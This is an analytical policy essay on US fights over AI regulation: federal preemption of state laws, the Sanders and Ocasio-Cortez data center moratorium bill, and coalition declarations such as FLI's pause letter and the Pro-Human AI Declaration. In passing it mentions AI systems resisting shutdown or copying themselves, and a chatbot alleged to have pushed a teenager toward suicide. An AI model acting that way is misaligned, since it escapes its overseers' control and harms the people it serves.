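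The economic benefit is harder to establish. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 but only 131 enacted, so companies have far fewer laws to follow than the number of bills suggests.

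The best objection to the 2025 proposal was that it contained no national standard. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's group Common Sense Media, said it would have stopped states from protecting people "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". The difficulty of following 50 sets of rules is a reason for Congress to write one set. Supporters could answer that a freeze on state laws would have given Congress time to do so, but the freeze would also have removed much of the industry's reason to want a federal law.

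### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the failed compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared especially about children's online safety and the Nashville music industry, according to Chow (2025) in *Marsha Blackburn*. Tennessee had passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives everyone a property right in their voice, including simulations that listeners can readily identify as theirs. A singer can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized imitation. She can also sue the distributor of software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. If she has an exclusive recording contract, her record company can sue too. The Act protects uses such as news and parody to the extent that the First Amendment does (AGORA, *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*, 2024).

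None of this stops a developer from training a model on her recordings. A general music generator would probably also fall outside the software rule, because its main purpose isn't to imitate one singer.

On June 29, 2025, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban from ten years to five. States could keep laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

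The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal by arguing that generally applicable laws would survive. A fraud law, for instance, applies whether or not the fraudster uses AI. It was less clear that laws states had written in response to AI would survive, because those laws burden AI by design. Tennessee's ELVIS Act never mentions AI by name, so the state could have argued that it was generally applicable, but might have had to win that argument in court. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. Even if Tennessee had eventually won, a company could have used the vague test to delay a singer's lawsuit.

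Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day, after loud criticism, especially from child safety groups. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. In a floor speech quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, she complained that Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital replicas, and said that states had acted instead.

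The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision after 4 a.m. on July 1, but that margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that Cruz voted for removal while claiming that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Only hours earlier, Steyer had also thought it might survive. Blackburn, who cared about musicians, had unusual influence because Republicans had very few votes to spare. They later passed the whole package 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

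### Which state laws the opponents wanted to keep

More than 130 organizations signed a letter against the compromise. They included the Music Artists Coalition, the NAACP, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter in favor of a pause in AI training. The new letter was about children, consumers and artists and did not mention catastrophic risk.

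Megan Garcia told senators that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity. She had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents West Coast dockworkers, objected that the moratorium would stop states from protecting workers from automation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects this and other objections, including an appeal from WGA East for people to call their senators.

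Groups concerned about catastrophic risk wanted to protect a different law, New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of frontier models. The state's legislature had just passed it.

| Reason for objecting | A state law or proposal at stake | What Congress could pass instead |
|---|---|---|
| Performers' likenesses | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The NO FAKES Act |
| Children's safety | A New York proposal to make chatbots give out suicide hotline details | National safety rules for chatbots |
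| Employment | Limits on automated hiring and on automation at work | National protections for workers |
| Catastrophic risk | New York's RAISE Act | Safety rules for frontier developers |

Conservatives had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium. Most Republican governors signed a letter against it, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led them, defended states' right to regulate AI. Others distrusted technology companies because they believed social media platforms had suppressed conservative speech. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), the activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

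### New attempts at preemption

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to put a ban in the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out. Eleven arts and media unions, including SAG-AFTRA, applauded that decision in a statement, *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025). They said they would support a federal law that protected people, but did not want Congress to block state laws before passing one.

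Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the national standard it sought would leave states free to regulate child safety and data center infrastructure. But an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI.

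States may still have yielded to federal pressure. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". His defiance did not seem to bother Republican voters, who gave him 69.5% of the vote in a primary that June against a sitting state senator.

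In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. The framework offered more in return than before, including child safety rules and a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas. It left disputes over training on copyrighted work to the courts.

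SAG-AFTRA, which had welcomed the defeat of preemption three months earlier, "strongly supports" this framework. In the statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the union asks Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act and does not mention preemption. The union may still dislike preemption, but a federal replica law would give its members much of what they wanted from the states. A government can weaken an alliance like the one of 2025 by satisfying its members one at a time, as Cruz had tried to do with Blackburn.

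### The position in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

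Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. States could not add their own requirements for these developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could keep their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. The bill would therefore restrict state laws about catastrophic risk, such as the one Fiefia proposed, much more than the laws that parents and unions wanted.

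Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard, so that states could keep any law that was more protective. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal floor would address the complaint that states get nothing in return, but companies could still have to follow different rules in different states. Butler would solve this by having Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states have less reason to add their own. Companies that wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard would probably dislike the result.

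### Why a pause is harder to pass

The groups that defeated the moratorium were a blocking coalition, like the British campaigners against the opt-out plan. Each member only had to prefer the existing laws to the proposal. They did not have to agree on when a restriction should be lifted, because they wanted only to remove the provision from the bill.

Senators could disagree about what the compromise would do and still have a reason to vote against it. Cantwell warned that the commerce secretary could use broadband money to force it on every state. Other opponents thought that many states would turn down a share of $500 million and keep their laws, leaving the patchwork intact.

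A bill to pause training would have to state which models it covered and what would end the pause. Supporters worried about extinction would want proof of safety rather than payment for training data, and that proof would not satisfy a dockworker worried about losing work. The sponsors could require both proof of safety and payment, but every added condition would give more people a reason to oppose the bill.

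Some opponents of the moratorium would probably oppose a pause as well. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that fought the moratorium, said everyone in the conservative movement agreed on the need to beat China. Governors who defended their right to regulate AI may also want the right to welcome its developers, which a national halt to training would take away. The 99 votes are therefore very weak evidence of how many senators would support a pause.

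The procedure for enacting a pause is also harder. Blackburn and Cantwell needed a simple majority in one chamber to remove the provision. A pause would need both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, more than the 56 seats Democrats will hold in January. It would also need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that blocking is easier than legislating. The same advantage would help opponents of the federal data center bill. AI companies, chipmakers and politicians worried about China could unite against a pause without agreeing on any other AI policy.

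Blocking federal preemption can still allow states to restrict AI. New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Chow gives Blackburn considerable credit for keeping such laws possible. The Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it lets them keep training models.

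## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt AI data centers

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers throughout the United States until Congress passes AI laws covering safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other concerns. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June.

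### The case in the findings

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins with sixteen findings, which explain why Congress is acting but don't restrict anything. The first ten are warnings about AI, and the other six are examples of experts and executives who have called for regulation or a pause.

Six of the ten warnings are mainly about jobs. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects it to eliminate half of all American white-collar jobs within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. The calls for regulation include the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in training.

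Only one of the bill's findings describes a data center, and none mentions household power bills. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is building the data center in Louisiana, and it will use three times as much electricity as the city of New Orleans.

The bill's findings are rather weak evidence. They quote predictions and cite no research on employment, and several of the people quoted run companies that attract investment by promising to automate work. The findings do show that the sponsors set out to restrict AI itself and chose data centers as the place to do it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

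### What the bill would halt

Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its computers do, if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or cool its hardware with liquid. Twenty megawatts would supply 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each.

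The equipment test is easy to apply, because an inspector can measure a power supply without knowing what software is running. But it also covers sites unrelated to AI. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather would count if it drew 25 megawatts and used liquid cooling, and the bill has no exemption for universities, hospitals or the government. A developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a large center into small adjacent ones, because the bill treats connected sites under the same control as one.

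Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished centers. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes server racks and other equipment, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. If it did not, a company could greatly increase its computing power without a new building.

The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for a company that builds anyway. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's electricity, water, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The reports would be useful to people living nearby but would not cover which models a company was training, so a developer could still keep a dangerous in-house model secret.

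### What the halt would leave alone

Existing data centers could keep running, companies could keep training models in them, and no one would have to withdraw a model. Developers could also improve their algorithms or move chips from serving customers to training. The halt would therefore slow AI mainly by limiting the growth of compute, and the effect would increase over several years as developers ran short of capacity.

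Employers could still replace staff with the AI they already have. A shortage of computing power might slow this by making AI more expensive, which is the best argument that halting construction would protect jobs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, who describe one future in which regulation and public skepticism keep the effects on employment "manageable". Their scenario concerns AI adoption in general, so it supports this bill only indirectly.

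A household whose power bill has already risen because of a nearby data center would get no refund, though the halt might prevent further increases. The companies that already own the largest centers might benefit, because no newcomer could build one to compete with them. That would worry people like Quintin Pope, who fear the concentration of AI more than its spread.

### What would end the halt

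The bill requires one or more new laws that "ensure" all of the following:

| Reason | What the new laws must ensure | What the condition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity | AI products |
| Jobs | Policies are in place to prevent job displacement due to AI | Employment generally |
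| Shared gains | The American people share in the wealth that the big technology companies generate | Technology companies |
| Utility bills | The center does not increase consumers' bills | Each center built or upgraded after the halt |
| Environment | The center does not harm the environment or worsen climate change | Each center built or upgraded after the halt |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject the center | Each center built or upgraded after the halt |
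| Public money | The center receives no government subsidy | Each center built or upgraded after the halt |
| Union labor | The center creates union jobs, with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements | Each center built or upgraded after the halt |

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

Some of the conditions are much harder to meet than others. Congress could ban subsidies in a sentence, but it could hardly ensure that no new data center harms the environment, since even one that runs on solar power needs land, concrete and steel. A strict reading of the environmental condition would make the halt permanent. Congress would presumably settle for tough limits on pollution and treat the condition as met.

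The safety condition is narrow. It requires approval before release, so it would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. The law proposed by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would cover such models and is stricter than the bill in this respect. The condition also requires only a system of approval, not proof that any particular model is safe, so the halt could end before the government had examined any model.

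The bill does not mention copyright. None of its conditions requires developers to get permission for their training data or pay for it, so a company could meet them all with a model trained on pirated books. Congress might share the technology companies' wealth through a tax or a dividend, but a novelist whose work they had copied would have no special claim to it. Performers might get a little more from the bill, because the words "privacy and civil rights" could support a rule against deepfakes, which Ocasio-Cortez mentioned when she announced the bill.

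The bill would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress has passed laws on all three of safety, jobs and data centers. If Congress passed a strong AI safety law in 2027 that required an agency to approve every frontier model before release but did not address jobs, the halt would continue. It would also continue if Congress protected every threatened job and gave Americans a share of AI profits but created no safety review.

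Congress could get around this because one Congress cannot bind the next. The safety law could include a sentence repealing the moratorium, and the halt would end with nothing done about jobs. Congress could also meet every condition in the table, and the halt would still continue until a law expressly ended it. This spares judges from deciding whether a statute really protects the future of humanity, but it makes the list of conditions more of a political promise than a legal guarantee.

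The promise could still matter a great deal once the halt was in force. Ending the halt would take a new law, which 41 senators can usually block. Senators who cared mainly about jobs could therefore refuse to let construction restart if they were offered only a safety law in return. They would have the same advantage that opponents of federal preemption had in 2025.

This is also the best argument for putting so many conditions in one bill. AI companies that now resist regulation would need Congress to regulate them before they could build new data centers, and each group in the coalition could hold out for its own conditions. The disadvantage is that a company that might accept safety rules in exchange for new data centers would have less reason to do so if it also had to wait for an agreement on wages and climate change.

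### Chip exports and the race with China

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the United States must pass to end its own halt. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, refers to advanced AI chips and computing hardware, but the bill also covers ordinary computers, networking equipment and storage if the buyer wants them for these purposes.

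Hardly any country would qualify to receive new American AI chips at first, because qualifying would require laws on subjects ranging from AI approval to union labor. Britain, Japan and India would probably lose access along with China. The export ban would also outlast the moratorium on construction, because the clause that ends the moratorium applies only to construction.

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, objects that a halt would help China in the AI race. In response, the sponsors point to the bill's export ban, which Sanders's Senate office says would stop a global race to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or build an AI "that destroys the planet".

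This answers part of the objection. China would find it harder to get American hardware, and other countries that depend on it would have a reason to pass similar laws. But Chinese companies make their own AI chips, and China could keep filling new data centers with them while American construction was halted. American allies might also buy Chinese chips, and would then feel less pressure to change their laws.

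The findings quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in support of slowing down, but both men made their support depend on other countries slowing down too. The bill would halt American construction whatever other countries did, so the quotations don't help the sponsors much.

### Unions and the industry

In April 2026 the leaders of several large unions joined Sanders at an event supporting a pause on AI development. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", according to the technology news site Futurism. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said the working class "has to get our fair share" of the profits. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted a human being, not a chatbot, to be in charge of society, though Futurism points out that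 her union has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of these remarks mentions data centers. They are closer to the bill's conditions on jobs and shared gains than to the halt itself. A federal law on automation might satisfy all three leaders without stopping any construction.

Construction unions have more to lose, because their members wire the buildings and fit the pipes, and a halt would put some of them out of work immediately. The bill offers them project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a building project before work begins, but only on centers built or upgraded after the halt. An electrician halfway through a two-year job would lose a year's work in return for better terms on projects that might never start. The AFL-CIO includes both construction unions and unions whose members fear automation, so its leaders have good reason to demand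 general protections and say little about construction.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the bill before its sponsors formally announced it. The group argued that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This argument is stronger than it would be against a halt limited to AI training, because the bill's definition includes large data centers that don't run AI.

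### Support in Congress

The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press report that PBS published in March as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The White House, by contrast, had published an AI framework days earlier that urged Congress to make data center permits easier to get, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator.

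The House bill had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, at the end of August, the latest count available, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Nine of them had joined when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. LegiScan lists no cosponsors for Sanders's Senate bill, which was still in the Commerce Committee. Both versions will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill and collect supporters again.

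Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a halt for narrower reasons. He wants a national moratorium until Congress can ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills" (Pallone's House office, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Energy and environmental rules could meet that condition even if Congress did nothing about jobs or AI safety. By late July he was treating a moratorium partly as a threat to win strict regulation, according to Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026).

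Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that his endorsement surprised colleagues and persuaded few of them. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated".

Some of the bill's supporters also emphasize local harms. The form letter on Food & Water Watch's campaign page for the bill, *Congress*, cites water, energy bills, climate change and the disruption of communities, but does not mention lost jobs or human extinction. Representative Terri Sewell of Alabama includes workers among her reasons, but her House office's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) emphasizes the demand for water and other public resources in her district.

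When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March, their summary of its safety condition included threats to "the future of humanity". In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Ocasio-Cortez's House office, 2026) replaced this phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the original phrase, so only the publicity had changed. She may have thought that voters would accept stability more readily as a reason for the bill.

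On November 17, two weeks after the midterm elections, a group of House Democrats, including newly elected members Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, called for Congress to pass the bill. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee, talked about energy prices, the electricity grid, air and water.

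McGovern's support could help the bill because the Rules Committee sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor. But even if the House passed the bill, President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto it.

### Were the November votes about AI?

On November 3, voters in 40 jurisdictions across ten states decided on data center restrictions and approved nearly all of them, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). J.P. Morgan Asset Management, cited by Cameron, found that 40 of 41 local measures went against development. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed new data centers in their own communities, and 56% called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

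Sanders responded by demanding a "national data center moratorium now", and gave the environment, jobs and "humanity's future" as the public's reasons. The results do not support such a broad interpretation, because the ballot measures concerned development in particular places. A voter could approve one because of noise, water, farmland or her electricity bill, even if she used ChatGPT every day. A local restriction can spare residents the problems of living beside a data center, but it is a poor way to limit AI because the developer can build in the next county.

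Cameron describes data centers as a proxy in these elections for wider concerns about affordability. That explanation fits Pingree's remarks and Pallone's conditions, and power bills probably influenced more votes than fear of advanced AI did. But pollsters did not ask voters to choose between these reasons, so nobody can confidently divide the 76% between them.

The opposition seems to have been partly about AI. Cameron reports that fears about employment helped fuel it, at a time when employers had blamed AI for about 121,000 announced job cuts in the first ten months of the year. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat in the House, hears from residents who worry about losing their jobs to AI as well as about higher bills. Janine Yorio, who runs Community Digital Technologies, argues that data centers have become the most visible part of the AI industry, and that host towns see other people making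 the money. If she is right, some voters used a local measure to express anger at an industry they had no other chance to vote on.

*Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026) reports an ABC News poll in which 66% of Americans opposed building more data centers anywhere in the country, nearly as many as the 72% who opposed them in their own communities. This is reasonably good evidence that opponents don't just want the centers built somewhere else. It is weak evidence of support for a pause in AI training, because a new center can raise electricity prices across a whole region.

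### Protecting power bills without a halt

Congress can address the most popular complaint without stopping construction. The House voted 417–3 in September for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full additional cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote. Critics called it largely symbolic because regulators would have to consider the charges but would not have to adopt them.

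Landsman wants a stronger version. He plans a "mega data center bill" for the next Congress that would combine rules on electricity costs, water, farmland and secret agreements with local officials (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Part of it would come from his No Harm Data Centers Act, which would make certain utilities charge large data centers for the power and infrastructure they use. MeriTalk reports a similar proposal from the Chamber of Progress, an industry-aligned policy group.

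| Measure | Size of center covered | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Above 20 megawatts with certain equipment, or any size if used for AI at scale | A halt to construction and upgrades |
| No Harm Data Centers Act (Landsman) | Above 50 megawatts | Centers pay for the power and infrastructure that serve them |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (Beyer and Barragán) | Above 50 megawatts | Annual public reports on environmental effects |
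| Ratepayer Protection Act | Above 100 megawatts | State regulators consider making centers pay for grid upgrades |
| Pay Your Own Way Act (Chamber of Progress proposal) | 100 megawatts or more | Centers pay the full additional cost of their electricity |

For people worried mainly about their power bills, Landsman's plan is better than a halt, because it would also cover data centers that are already running and would not put builders out of work. A large AI company could probably afford the charges and might welcome them if they made towns more willing to accept its data centers. If Congress passes such a law, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill could lose many of the people who now support a halt, leaving those worried about jobs, the environment and catastrophic risk.

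## Joint declarations by unions, artists, churches and safety groups

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wrote separate conditions into their bill for groups with different complaints about AI, but the organizers of a joint declaration need wording that every group will sign. Across five campaigns between 2023 and 2026, the signers changed from mostly AI researchers and technology executives to a mix that included actors, teachers, evangelical Christians and human rights groups. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized three of the five.

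### The 2023 pause letter

In its March 2023 letter, FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also demanded that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*.

One of several questions about what AI might do to society is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Others concern propaganda, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilization. The signers objected to unelected technology leaders making such decisions, and many workers make a similar complaint about consent.

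But the letter did not make the end of the pause depend on jobs. Companies were supposed to spend the six months writing safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and a model that followed those protocols could still have automated any amount of work. A separate list of requests to governments included institutions to cope with economic disruption. The letter did not mention copyright.

The best-known signers came from technology and research. Global Relay's *Musk and global tech experts urge pause in AI development* names Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

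Others in the field disagreed, including DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023). No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk later started a competing laboratory, xAI.

### Hollywood and California's SB 1047

In 2024 actors and filmmakers supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from AI, though it offered them almost nothing as artists. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely.

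The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It would not have halted AI development, so it needed no condition for ending a halt.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill. More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians, including J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Shonda Rhimes, then signed their own open letter. They cited biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and said the bill was meant to protect everyone, not artists in particular.

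A week before the filmmakers' letter, Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA had championed, so the filmmakers did not need to support SB 1047 to get those bills signed. Their letter is therefore unusually good evidence that artists will campaign on catastrophic risk for its own sake, though they risked little by supporting the bill, since it would have restricted only a few very large developers.

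Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next statement, published on October 22, 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably.

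The signers' reasons were much broader than their demand. They included human extinction and, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity. As in 2023, the signers did not mention copyright.

The public buy-in condition lets people keep the ban in place for reasons other than safety. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, a worker who expected it to take her job could still oppose it, and the ban would continue if enough other people did too. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or which scientists would have to agree. The ban also would not restrict an AI system that could do most office work but was not superintelligent.

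Even prominent signers described the demand differently. Russell said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. That is a surprisingly mild description of a prohibition that might never end. Signers may want a prohibition that lasts a few years or a permanent one, depending on whether they expect developers ever to meet the safety requirement.

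More than 800 people had signed by the day of publication, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. People Matters reported that Musk did not sign this time. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, told the outlet that the aim was to give people "social permission" to talk about the subject.

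### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. They did not know who else would be there until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). FLI deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures program, had noticed that corporate interests tended to take over such meetings because of their size and money.

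The Future of Life Institute's conference website lists people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and PauseAI US. It also lists Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death. The list includes a representative of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main federation of American unions, but no union of actors, writers or musicians. That may help explain why the final text has so little about creative work.

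According to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opened the meeting by accusing AI companies of running a "race to replace" people. Participants discussed lost jobs, chatbots that imitate intimacy, and unions as a check on corporate power. FLI had already held several drafting workshops. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but had helped with the draft.

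Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly the participants reached common positions on children, autonomous weapons and legal rights for machines. Even the least popular item won approval from 94% of those attending.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI published the result on March 4, 2026. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counts 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. AFP counted 34, probably because a draft listed the principle on honesty about AI capabilities twice.

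*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the October 2025 prohibition on superintelligence and the two conditions for lifting it. It adds that AI systems must not be designed in a way that lets them copy themselves, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve". Highly autonomous systems would need an independent review before development, unless people could obviously control them. These rules would also apply to models a company uses only internally.

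Two principles deal with work. One is that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly". The other is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". Taken literally, the second would prevent an employer from automating a workplace on its own authority, but it does not specify who would vote or on what. A union might take it to mean collective bargaining, while a conservative signer might think a vote in Congress was enough. The principles do not mention layoffs, retraining or the right to bargain.

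Creators get even less, because no principle requires a developer to ask permission for copyrighted work or pay for it. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets. This might help an actor whose recorded voice a developer had used, but it would not cover a novel, which is not personal data. Labels on AI-generated content could also help buyers find work made by people.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) addresses creative work and jobs most directly in its preamble, which describes people "replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs". In the PDF, only the institute signs the preamble. The other signers "agree with the spirit of" the principles that follow, so an organization could add its name without accepting the exact wording of any of them.

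The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the "spirit" of the principles and published a supplementary statement with eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The institute also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. These additions suggest what organized labor found missing from the principles. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, although Nguyen's article originally said it had.

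The signers included political opponents and people with very different interests in AI:

| Kind of signer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Conservative media and research groups | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, the Institute for Family Studies |
| Progressive and consumer groups | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Ralph Nader |
| Labor and performers | The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
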